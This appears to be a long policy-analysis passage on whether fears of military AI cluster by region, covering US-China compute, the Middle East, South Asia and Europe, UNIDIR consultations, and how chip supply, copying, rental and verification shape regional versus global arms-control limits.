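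China's main shortage is chips, and electricity is much less of a problem. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each one is far weaker. It cannot get enough of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and export controls prevent its manufacturers from getting the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

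Chinese companies can use more computing power than Huawei's output provides, because they also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The 2026 total is only about four times the capacity of Colossus 2 alone. Foreign cloud services account for 1 million of the 2026 total and 2.8 million of the 2027 total, so their share would rise from about a fifth to almost a third. A growing share of China's compute may therefore be outside China, which would make a map of the rivalry based on national territory less accurate.

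The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. The same institute estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute, but that its models are only six and a half months ahead. Heffernan reports the institute's explanation that this compute advantage should produce a lead of about thirteen months, but that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of that through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. China rejects the accusation that its companies do this maliciously. The lead also varies by task. In March 2026 the best Chinese model was only about 2.7 per cent behind the best American one in a ranking based on users' preferences, but a later American and British assessment found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was significantly worse than the newest American models at cyber tasks.

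Chinese spending is unlikely to close the compute gap with the United States soon. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Chan concluded that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and human-level AI. However, the competition may not come down to those two things. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries are following different paths and that the competition is splitting into many separate contests. If so, each country could lead in some of them for years.

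### An arms competition or a cold war?

*Artificial Intelligence 'Arms Dynamics'* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2024) analyses the rivalry using another part of Barry Buzan's work. In 1987 Buzan objected to treating every military build-up as an arms race, because he thought it normal for states to modernise their weapons as technology advances. He used "arms dynamic" for the whole range of behaviour, from maintaining an existing military position to an arms race, in which states arm so intensely that it could lead to war. Arms competition lies between the two, with states responding to each other at a lower intensity.

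Buzan offered three explanations for why states arm. In the action-reaction model, they respond to threats from abroad. In the domestic structure model, the pressure to arm comes from inside the country, for example from military laboratories and arms companies, to which Shkurti Özdemir adds private technology firms. The third explanation, the technological imperative, is that civilian and military technology keep advancing together, so any state that stops advancing falls behind. Buzan saw this as the setting in which the other two operate.

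Shkurti Özdemir describes the rivalry between the United States and China as an arms competition, because neither wants a direct war, at least in the short term. In this account, foreign threats and domestic interests both contribute, but the technological imperative is the main force. If that is right, better relations would not be enough to stop the competition, because each government would still fear falling behind the technology itself, even if it trusted the other. The same reasoning applies to Japan or France, so it counts against seeing the rivalry as purely regional.

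The study has some weaknesses as evidence on this point. It covers only the United States and China, on the ground that other countries are far behind, so it cannot show how much neighbours matter. Its introduction also describes the rivalry as an arms race, which is hard to reconcile with its conclusion. A review in Insight Turkey, where Shkurti Özdemir is assistant editor, praised the book but called for more discussion of whether Cold War models suit a technology so embedded in civilian life. The finding also depends on how "arms race" is defined. Shkurti Özdemir looks mainly at the likelihood of war, while Scharre looks at the growth of military spending, so a rivalry could count as an arms race under only one of these definitions.

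He and Heeks examine the idea of an "AI cold war", which became popular after an article in *Wired* in October 2018. They reviewed 62 academic publications that use the phrase, along with policy documents. Writers who accept the idea point to the military uses of AI, rising investment and a contest between democratic and authoritarian government. Critics make several objections:

- The threat from China is exaggerated, much as Americans once overestimated Soviet bombers and missiles.
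- American technology companies benefit from the story, because it helps them resist regulation and win public money.
- Talk of a cold war may provoke the hostility it describes, and it discourages research and regulation across borders.
- A story about two superpowers leaves out everyone else. By one count of company patents, the European Union is level with China.

Parts of the objection about exaggeration have held up better than others. He and Heeks reviewed work published by 2024, some of which relied on figures such as the number of notable models each country had produced, 61 for the United States and 15 for China. Chinese models have since come within months of American ones in capability. The compute figures still support the critics. The point about patents is weaker than it looks, because training models requires compute rather than patents, and European companies have far less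 compute than American ones.

The objection about commercial interests has good support. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology executives promoted the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, used it in an essay against AI safety regulation. But executives can profit from a true claim, so this evidence is more useful for explaining why the story is popular than for judging whether it is accurate.

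### Is the fear equal on both sides?

Americans speak more openly about their fear of losing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* finds that Republicans and Democrats agree on the need to stop China from dominating AI, though they disagree about regulation. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended building human-level AI through a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of private conversations with President Biden's senior officials, in which the subject always came back to China.

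Rendall and colleagues do not see an equivalent Chinese effort to reach superintelligence first. They observe that China neither talks nor acts as if it were racing to do so, at least in public, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls typical of the nuclear arms race. Washington has also behaved inconsistently, repeatedly loosening its restrictions on chip sales to China. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations linked to the United States have created and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to superintelligence. The Transformer article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so these two sources are not independent.

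China's public silence is also weak evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that Beijing debates policy in private, so scholars must infer its intentions from official messages and changes in the rules. Some of those messages sound competitive. In October 2018, Xi told the country to take the high ground in core AI technologies. Rendall and colleagues themselves cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Their judgement is reasonable given what China has shown so far, but a secret programme or a quick change of policy would be hard to detect from outside.

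China's leaders clearly fear American power in AI, but they seem to worry mainly that the United States will hold China back and keep a stronger army, while Washington worries that China will overtake the United States. He and Heeks report that Beijing condemns a "cold war mentality" in American efforts to cut off Chinese companies from technology and investment. They also cite a review of Chinese-language articles by military experts, most of whom saw serious obstacles to using AI in the Chinese armed forces and expected the United States to keep its lead.

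The two countries therefore fear each other, but probably not equally, at least about superintelligence. The United States sounds more alarmed, even though it has sixteen times as much training compute as China. Commercial lobbying and the openness of American politics, where officials have to argue for money in public, explain some of this. Another reason is that the best American models are only six months ahead, and it is easy to imagine losing that lead. The imbalance may not last. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is already doing so.

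### Could East Asia settle it alone?

The third indicator is whether the states of a region could resolve the problem without outsiders. Even if China, Japan, Taiwan, the two Koreas and the members of ASEAN all kept an agreement to limit military AI, American ships and aircraft would still patrol the western Pacific, so China would be unlikely to accept limits that did not apply to them. East Asia fails this test because the United States could wreck the agreement by staying out.

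The result changes if the United States counts as a member of the region, as it might under Paul's definition. A regional pact on uncrewed ships and aircraft around Taiwan would then include the countries whose forces are most likely to meet there. Taiwan's participation would be a serious difficulty, because Beijing does not accept it as a state. The pact would also not cover the sentry guns on the Korean border unless the two Koreas wanted to include them.

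No regional pact would deal with advanced AI, because only Washington and Beijing could agree to limit training in Tennessee and Inner Mongolia. Even they might need help from other governments. If Chinese companies do rent almost a third of their compute abroad in 2027, the governments that host those data centres, including some in Southeast Asia, would have to report what the chips are used for.

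## Do AI fears form clusters in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe?

States in the Middle East, South Asia and Europe clearly fear some of their neighbours' drones, but there is much less evidence that they fear their neighbours' AI. The two fears are easy to confuse, and if every drone counted as AI, almost any border dispute would look like an AI rivalry. Bin Nasser explains in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Regional Security, Threat Perceptions* (2025) that people often use "autonomous" and "AI" interchangeably, although an autonomous machine may only follow preset rules, while AI lets it respond to changing conditions. Soliman (2025), in *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion*, counts the Turkish Bayraktar TB2 among AI drones, although a crew on the ground controls it and decides when it fires.

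### The Middle East

Writing for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) before the United States and Israel fought Iran in 2026, Bin Nasser describes military AI programmes in four states. Israel probably has the strongest technology. It was the first country in the region to reveal that it patrolled a border with fully automated vehicles, and its officers say the army used AI in Gaza in 2021. In the later Gaza war, it reportedly used two systems, Habsora and Lavender, to compare intelligence sources and find patterns that could inform commanders' decisions. It also reportedly killed an Iranian scientist in 2020 with a remote-controlled weapon that used some AI.

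Iran is at an earlier stage, partly because sanctions limit its access to AI technology. It has concentrated on military uses, and has reportedly tested AI on a small scale for drone swarms and air defence. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have much more money. Both have shown home-built autonomous vehicles and drones at arms fairs, and they increasingly use AI in air defence, reconnaissance and logistics. However, they seem to get much of the technology from foreign suppliers or joint ventures. Bin Nasser warns that outsiders can rarely verify what Iran or Israeli arms companies claim about their systems.

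He considers an arms race in military AI highly likely. Middle Eastern states have repeatedly armed to get ahead of each other or avoid falling behind, and outside powers have been keen to sell to them. Seven of the world's 25 largest arms importers between 2017 and 2021 were in the region. An AI race could also move faster than earlier ones, because an AI-enabled drone takes less money and industry to build than an advanced ballistic missile, and because no treaty restricts transfers of military AI as treaties do for nuclear technology. States that fell behind might turn to cyberattacks and armed groups.

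Bin Nasser also cites studies which claim that half of all arms races end in conflict. He doesn't conclude that an AI race would, and the figure is a poor guide. States that expect a war have good reason to arm for it, so an arms race may be a result of the danger as much as a cause. The figure also depends on which military build-ups count as arms races, and scholars disagree about that.

In one of his scenarios, fear would spread well beyond a single pair of enemies. A hypersonic missile can change course in flight, and AI might let it do so several times. Officers watching early-warning radar might not know which country it was heading for, let alone which target. Several governments could then have to treat the same launch as a possible attack on themselves.

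Civilian AI might alarm a country's neighbours before any army uses it. Bin Nasser describes a latent-capability race, in which a state invests heavily in civilian AI and its neighbours invest to catch up because they suspect the investment will have military uses later. He compares this to a country learning to make its own nuclear fuel, which could later help it build a bomb. In both cases, neighbours may overestimate what the country can do. This mistake is easier to make with AI, because companies do most of the work and nobody can neatly separate military spending from civilian spending. He thinks such a race may already have begun.

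The evidence for it is mainly large investments. Saudi Arabia has announced a $40 billion AI fund, and an Emirati investment company could hold more than $100 billion in assets within a few years. But bin Nasser cites a forecast that AI will add $135 billion to the Saudi economy in 2030, about an eighth of national output, and a government that believed this would invest regardless of what its neighbours did. Saudi Arabia and the UAE do seem to be competing for regional leadership in AI, and bin Nasser suggests that either might eventually use a lead to deny the technology to others. This does not amount to fear, and he names no government that has called a neighbour's civilian AI a threat.

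Bin Nasser's findings on how states had behaved are evidence against an arms race. He found that AI had not yet changed any Middle Eastern state's military doctrine, and he saw no reaction in the region to the military uses of AI he describes. Few governments had publicly expressed concern. He reasonably replies that officials may worry without saying so, but that leaves the arms race as a forecast, and he admits that this kind of analysis tends to be speculative. In early 2025, the region had no visible cluster of AI fears by the first two indicators (whether governments name their neighbours and whether their programmes follow their neighbours'), despite having some of the most bitter rivalries in the world.

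The 2026 war produced a clear reaction, but mostly to weapons that need little AI. Iran fired about 7,000 drones and missiles at countries in the region in six weeks, according to *Gulf looks to diversify its security alliances* (Martin, 2026). Defenders intercepted about 85 per cent, so they missed roughly 1,000. Over six months, Iran aimed nearly 3,000 drones and missiles at the UAE alone, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). The basic model of Iran's Shahed drone flies to coordinates entered before launch. It is dangerous chiefly because it is cheap and Iran can launch so many.

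The Gulf states responded by buying more arms. Semafor's *Gulf states are rearming rapidly as Iran war reignites* cites a count of at least 20 major purchases and deployments since March, including Patriot air defences for Qatar and upgrades for the UAE's fighter jets. In November, Airforce Technology's *Gulf militaries rewrite procurement priorities* (2026) reported that the war with Iran and the resurgence of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had exposed gaps in Gulf arsenals. One would expect states to buy Patriots and upgrade jets after any heavy bombardment, so these purchases are weak evidence about fears of AI.

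AI is involved mainly in defence against drones. In Khaleej Times' *Has US-Iran war changed drone warfare?* (2026), an executive at EDGE, an arms company owned by Abu Dhabi, listed swarms and "AI-enabled autonomous platforms" among the new threats. He said large attacks leave operators too little time to deal with each drone, so countries want systems that combine radar, jamming, AI and cheap interceptors. EDGE sells such equipment and benefits from describing the threat this way, but the explanation is plausible. It suggests that one state's cheap drones could start an AI race by pushing its neighbours to automate their air defences, even if the attacker used hardly any AI.

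The Middle East clearly fails the third indicator, whether a region's states could settle the problem without outsiders. The United States was a party to the war, and its forces in the Gulf increasingly rely on AI and uncrewed systems, according to AGSI's *Emerging Technologies and U.S. Military Power in the Gulf*. Al-Monitor's *How Iran war is giving China an opening in Gulf drone market* (2026) reports that China has won a growing share of that market with cheaper products that come with fewer restrictions. If Iran and the Gulf states agreed to limit drones, Iran would still face Israel and the United States. Israel has stayed away from the UN conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

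Some evidence points the other way. Bin Nasser regards the 2023 reconciliation between Saudi Arabia and Iran as largely the region's own work, although China hosted the formal agreement. But the reconciliation did not stop Iran from attacking Saudi Arabia three years later. Gulf governments have since sought protection from outside the region. Martin notes that even before the war, Saudi Arabia had signed a security pact with Pakistan and the UAE a deal with India, so the Gulf now has ties to both sides of South Asia's main rivalry.

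### South Asia

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both sides used drones on a large scale. Both have nuclear weapons, so anything that speeds up a crisis between them is especially dangerous. The claim that AI sped up this one comes mainly from meetings that UNIDIR helped to run that year. Afina, in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026), reports that participants thought AI-driven capabilities had helped to accelerate recent escalation in South Asia, and that this showed how conventional fighting could turn nuclear. Afina does not name the speakers or the systems they had in mind, and the discussion was open to academics, companies and campaigners as well as officials. The report is good evidence that people worry about AI in South Asia, but only weak evidence that it affected the fighting.

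The worry is reasonable because armies increasingly use AI to sort intelligence and suggest responses. If both sides decide faster, each has less time to find out that a report is false. A few governments told UNIDIR that such systems raised the risk of a conventional war becoming a nuclear one. Participants also said an enemy could secretly corrupt a system's data before anyone switched it on, so that the fault would appear only in a crisis.

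India's deployments are better evidence of which countries it fears than its 2018 national AI strategy. By 2023 its army had set up more than 140 AI surveillance systems, with cameras, drones, sensors and radar, to watch its borders with China and Pakistan, according to Soliman. The strategy justified India's interest in AI by its large population and fast-growing economy, which is a general ambition rather than a sign that it fears a neighbour. A list of 75 defence projects, ranging from cyber security to drones, followed in 2022.

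The border systems only partly satisfy the second indicator. India put them on its borders with two rivals, China and Pakistan, but nothing suggests that it was responding to either country's AI. It would want to watch both borders even if neither neighbour had any AI, because Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly clash on their border in 2020 and India has long accused Pakistan of letting militants cross into Kashmir.

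China also matters to India as a technological competitor. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap model in January 2025, India's technology minister praised it and compared it with India's own approach to investment. Soliman adds that the release worried people in India's technology and security sectors, who doubted the country could keep up. India also began working on AI with Israel in 2021 and with the United States in 2022, with an emphasis on defence. Its AI programme therefore depends partly on countries outside the region.

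These ties make it hard for India and Pakistan to reach an agreement on their own. India could move a surveillance system or a drone unit from the Chinese border to the Pakistani one, so Pakistan must consider everything India builds against China. India could not safely give up those systems in a deal with Pakistan alone, and it has long objected to regional arms control for similar reasons. China, in turn, measures itself against the United States. Fear of AI in South Asia may therefore run in a chain from Pakistan through India and China to the United States, which fits Buzan's idea of an Asian supercomplex better than a self-contained region.

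Two neighbours in such a chain could still agree on confidence-building measures such as hotlines, which would not require India to disarm against China. Participants in the UNIDIR meetings stressed the need for such measures because they saw little trust between South Asian governments.

### Europe

Of the three regions, Europe has the clearest example of the second indicator, neighbours developing military AI in response to each other. In the war in Ukraine, both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. A drone that can recognise its own target, as Russia's Lancet can, may be able to complete an attack after losing its signal, so each side's jamming gives the other a reason to add AI.

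The war's influence on AI programmes in the rest of Europe is less clear. Russia's western neighbours fear its drones. About 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace one night in September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some down. At UNIDIR's 2025 meeting for Europe and North America, a number of delegations mentioned the war among the reasons for growing demand for military AI. That comes close to governments saying that their programmes respond to a neighbour. But the meeting also included the United States and Canada, and Afina notes that industry has accelerated the trend, so some of the demand may reflect companies' marketing.

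Delivery dates can also be misleading. Poland, one of the TB2 buyers Soliman lists, ordered its drones in 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It received the last ones in 2024, so the purchase might look like a response to the invasion.

NATO members may also have similar AI policies for a reason unrelated to fear. During an earlier round of meetings, several of them acknowledged that the alliance's AI strategy had influenced their own (Afina, *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, 2024). Two members that adopt similar policies in the same year may simply be following that strategy. The fear in Europe is mainly between Russia and the countries to its west. France and Germany, for example, do not arm against each other's AI.

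That line fits awkwardly with the regional map that Buzan and Wæver drew in 2003, which put the European Union and the former Soviet area in separate security complexes. On that map, Poland's greatest fear comes from outside its region. The theory can accommodate this because it allows complexes to merge when the enmity between them becomes intense enough. An agreement among EU members would still leave out the country they are most worried about.

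Even an agreement that included Russia and Ukraine would probably need the United States to take part. Most of Europe relies on American forces for its defence, and Russia would be unlikely to accept limits on its own drones while American ones remained in Poland or Romania. Some suppliers of drone parts are also outside Europe, and even Russia's Lancet drone uses American computers.

The war has also influenced regions outside it. Russia has used Iranian-designed Shahed drones against Ukraine since 2022, so Ukrainian companies had years of practice countering them before Iran fired them at the Gulf. Martin reports that Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE have signed deals with Ukraine, hoping to obtain its interceptor technology, because the more expensive American interceptors will probably be scarce for years. Turkish companies also link the regions. Soliman counts export agreements for the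 TB2 drone with 35 countries, and its buyers include Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Bangladesh. These countries have increasingly similar weapons but different enemies, so it is risky to infer from their use of the same type of drone that they share a fear.

### How officials describe the risks

UNIDIR's consultations allow a rough comparison between regions. South Korea and the Netherlands, later joined by Spain, convened two rounds of five meetings before international summits on military AI, and Afina attended all ten. The 2024 meetings took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online. A one-day forecasting exercise preceded each one except the online meeting. The 2025 meetings took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and each included a tabletop exercise in which participants worked through a fictional conflict.

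Many of the same risks came up everywhere, but governments ranked them differently:

- **Asia:** In 2024, some states worried most about malicious groups obtaining AI, some about humanitarian harm, and others about nuclear and regional stability. They were also keen to use AI to protect their borders at sea.
- **The Middle East and nearby regions:** The 2024 meeting in Istanbul, which also covered south-eastern Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia, paid particular attention to armed groups and how to hold them accountable. In Islamabad a year later, several states expressed deep concern about AI and nuclear weapons.
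- **Africa:** States emphasised armed groups in both rounds. In 2024 they disagreed about whether AI in nuclear command systems was relevant to them.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean:** Governments saw little danger of war between states and worried more about organised crime and human rights.

The change between Istanbul and Islamabad may reflect greater fear of nuclear escalation after the fighting of May 2025, which ended only five weeks before the Islamabad meeting. It may also reflect a different group of countries, with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, now the co-host. Neither round had a separate meeting for South Asia, so the reports don't show separately what India and Pakistan think of each other.

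In the 2025 round, a number of participants across regions said they considered conflicts involving armed groups a greater risk than wars between states. This counts against the idea of regional clusters, at least in its simple form, where governments fear neighbouring governments. The danger can still be regional, because armed groups cross borders and neighbours sometimes support them. But fear of each other gives governments a reason to compete over AI, and they have a reason to cooperate if they fear the same insurgents.

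This evidence doesn't measure how afraid governments are. Diplomats in a meeting about "responsible" AI have good reason to talk about law and safeguards, and few would name the host or another guest as a threat. Afina mostly writes of "some" or "a number of" states without identifying or counting them. A government that said nothing may have been unconcerned or may have preferred not to reveal its plans.

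In the 2025 tabletop exercise, participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict: electronic warfare equipment, a swarm of surveillance drones or ships, and software to help commanders make decisions. For each purchase, each participant voted for three of ten safeguards. Afina converted the votes into percentages for each region because attendance varied. The table shows some results for two of the systems.

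| Share of each region's votes (%) | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Electronic warfare** | | | | | |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 17.0 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| Independent outside review | 2.2 | 0 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Regular legal reviews | 13.3 | 14.7 | 23.3 | 12.5 | 3.0 |
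| **Decision support** | | | | | |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Independent outside review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Seller discloses new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

Some of these percentages rest on very few people. The Latin American figures for electronic warfare are consistent with 24 votes, which would mean about eight voters, and the European and North American figures with 30 votes, or about ten voters. One changed vote would move those results by three or four percentage points. The European and North American column for decision support adds up to only about 93 per cent across all ten safeguards, so it may contain an error. Afina treats the results as indicative and does not present them as the regions' positions.

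The regions agreed most closely on legal reviews of decision-support software, which got between 16 and 19 per cent of the votes in every region. Participants said such software could directly affect civilians and how an army applies the laws of war. The regions disagreed more about who should look after a system once a government has bought it. Europeans and North Americans were fairly open to outside reviewers. A number of participants from West Asia and the Middle East insisted that the state should take over maintenance, and some gave the reason that government agencies do much of the region's research.

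The ballot had no question about which countries participants feared, so it cannot show whether their fears cluster by region. The closest evidence comes from West Asia and the Middle East, where some participants linked their wish for control to the risk of outsiders interfering with systems near sensitive borders. Those outsiders could be hostile neighbours or the foreign companies that built the systems.

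## Which features of AI favour regional limits, and which favour global ones?

Short range most clearly favours regional limits. Wider agreements make more sense where people can copy software, companies can rent computing power abroad, or civilian and military AI overlap. The concentration of chip production favours neither, since it gives a few supplier states on three continents power over everyone else. Most AI systems combine several of these features, so the right group of states depends on which feature matters most.

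### When can a regional cap hold?

Neighbouring countries within range of each other's short-range drones could in principle agree to limit them without involving anyone else. But if one of them keeps its drones mainly to deter a stronger country outside the agreement, it cannot safely accept a limit that would suit its weaker neighbour.

In a hypothetical case, State C, a large power outside the region, holds 100 units of some military capability, such as drone squadrons. State A feels safe with 60 per cent of C's force, so it wants 60 units. Its neighbour B feels safe with 70 per cent of A's force, so it wants 42. A mediator proposes that A and B each hold no more than 40. B could accept this, because it would want only 28 units if A held 40. A would refuse, because C would still have 100 units, so A would still want 60.

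Now suppose C cuts its force to 60. A then wants 36 units and B about 25, both below the cap that A had refused. The cap holds as long as C has 66 units or fewer. The outsider's behaviour made the difference, while the relationship between A and B stayed the same.

The cap can work on its own if C disappears and A and B respond only to each other. Suppose A now wants 60 per cent of B's force, while B still wants 70 per cent of A's. If both hold 40 units, A wants 24 and B wants 28, so neither has a reason to exceed the cap. The same is true of any equal cap as long as neither state wants more than the other has. If each wants a lead of 20 per cent, each will want 48 units when the other has 40, and the cap will need inspections and penalties to hold, which A and B could still arrange between themselves.

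The example shows that negotiators need to find out whom each member is arming against, even though real governments do not work from fixed percentages and nobody can count AI capability in neat units. India is roughly in A's position, with China as C and Pakistan as B.

### Copying and renting

A cap can also fail through leakage, when the limited activity moves to places or states that the limit does not cover. Suppose A and B want to match each other exactly and each keeps 40 units at home, but B rents another 20 abroad. A now faces 60 units and wants 60 of its own, so the cap breaks down even though B never exceeded it at home.

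AI is hard to contain because a trained model is just a set of files, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the top open models total about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government that had trained a dangerous model could delete it and still be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remained. Barnett concludes that preventing the training of such a model is far easier than containing it afterwards.

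Advanced AI models can be copied, which favours an agreement among all the states that can train them, wherever they are, because a single state outside the agreement could supply everyone else. Neighbouring states could still promise each other not to put a copied model into their weapons.

Rented computing creates a different gap, because a limit on the chips within a state's borders does not cover those its companies rent abroad. The limit has to apply to companies wherever they rent chips, or include the countries that host the data centres. Those countries may be far from the states whose rivalry prompted the limit, and they earn money from hosting.

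Restrictions can cause leakage. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to openly published models without offering an alternative pushes their users to less visible places. Its evidence includes the spread of compressed copies and a shift to online services in other countries. This suggests that users move, but it is weaker evidence about how much danger moves with them, since most people who want a cheap model are harmless.

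### Telling military AI from civilian AI

An agreement limited to military AI requires the parties to recognise which AI is military. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, uses the term "dual-use distinguishability" for how easily a state can tell a technology's military applications from its civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, an aggressive state can pass off a military project as civilian, and a peaceful state struggles to prove that its project is harmless. Rivals may then treat all of the technology as military, which makes the security dilemma worse.

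Kot argues that distinguishability depends on more than the technology itself. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart by the technology alone, because data, algorithms and compute serve almost any purpose, and more capable models can switch between tasks more easily. Governments also consider how often a firm supplies the army and how much control the state has over it. They judge the whole country in a similar way, by how closely its civilian and military industries are connected and how far private business must follow the state's wishes. This helps to explain why Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips troubles Washington less than China's technological rise.

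The theory may explain why American chip controls are so broad. From the 1990s, the United States generally approved exports to China for civilian use and refused those that would directly and significantly help the Chinese military. Officials found it harder to tell the two apart as China tied its companies more closely to the state and the army, and blacklisted companies could reappear under other names. Kot concludes that this pushed Washington from controls on particular users towards restrictions on the whole country.

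Kot acknowledges that a single case is a weak basis for a general theory. The case also has another possible explanation, since some observers thought the 2022 controls were meant to hold back China's economy. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies developing China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Even if that is true, Washington may doubt that these companies could refuse a request from Beijing. Beijing has similar grounds for suspicion. Kot cites research finding that public and private institutions are even more intertwined in American defence innovation than in China's.

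Wider agreements generally work better when military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI. Neighbouring countries that cannot separate the two have to restrict both, and their companies lose business to competitors elsewhere. Few governments would accept that unless the competitors faced the same rules. The problem is smaller for armed drones, which are recognisable whatever software they run.

### What inspectors can find

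Nuclear inspectors can often measure what they need to know. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet-designed missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can determine what an AI system will do, so most proposals for inspecting advanced AI focus on chips.

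In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide that work into monitoring known sites, tracking new chips and finding hidden sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if a dangerous system needs fewer chips, because inspectors would already know where the chips were. Finding hidden sites fails first. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like an ordinary building.

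The records also have large gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it searched only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and it attributed another 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Those chips are not necessarily hidden, but the uncertainty is large enough to matter to a government deciding whether to trust a rival.

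Better methods will make small sites more important. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, a system that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, if training took the same time.

Developers may also spread training across many small clusters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that this makes undeclared sites harder for inspectors to find, though whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help.

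Nearby inspectors might arrive sooner, but hostile neighbours have particular reason to fear what those inspectors would see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors do not learn other secrets. Even a good inspection of known military sites may not be enough. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that armies could use nominally civilian chips, and that some dangerous uses may have no easily recognisable facility. It proposes security devices on chips to block forbidden uses and, more speculatively, suggests that these devices could shut down a chip operating a military drone.

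When inspection is difficult, regional limits have an advantage only for things that neighbours can see, such as drones near a border. Limits on advanced AI require information from every country that might have a significant number of chips.

### The suppliers' lever

Advanced AI chips depend on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make the fast memory. The governments of these countries could keep most new chips from a buyer without needing the buyer's consent. This group is neither regional nor global, and its controls would restrain other countries but not the suppliers themselves.

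Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways around American chip controls. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), a licence requirement from November 2023 covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even when they operate elsewhere. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to ship advanced chips to its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could rent the same chips from somebody else there. Barik, in *Why US is tightening AI chip restrictions amid the Nvidia-China controversy*, calls such rentals in Malaysia and Singapore a significant loophole.

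*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on abilities they don't provide: checking who uses a chip after its sale, detecting shipments through third countries and preventing rented access.

The United States tried to close the rental loophole in November 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the new rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

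WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also applies to data centres run by American companies. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials see a high risk of diversion there. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the sales. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that this requirement belongs to a set of controls headed "Regional stability". The heading is misleading here, because Brazil is on the list due to the chip trade and has no part in the security rivalries of the four Southeast Asian countries.

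Satellites will do little to help enforce the rental limit. Even if each of those 330 chips did the work of three H100s, the limit would be only a tenth of the smallest capacity satellites can reliably detect. The rule therefore depends on data centres disclosing their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, officials will presume that the exporter knows of a violation, so exporters have a strong reason to ask for that information.

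According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. A customer might stay below it by renting from many unconnected sites, which is another gap and a harder one to close. Advances in distributed training would make this workaround more useful.

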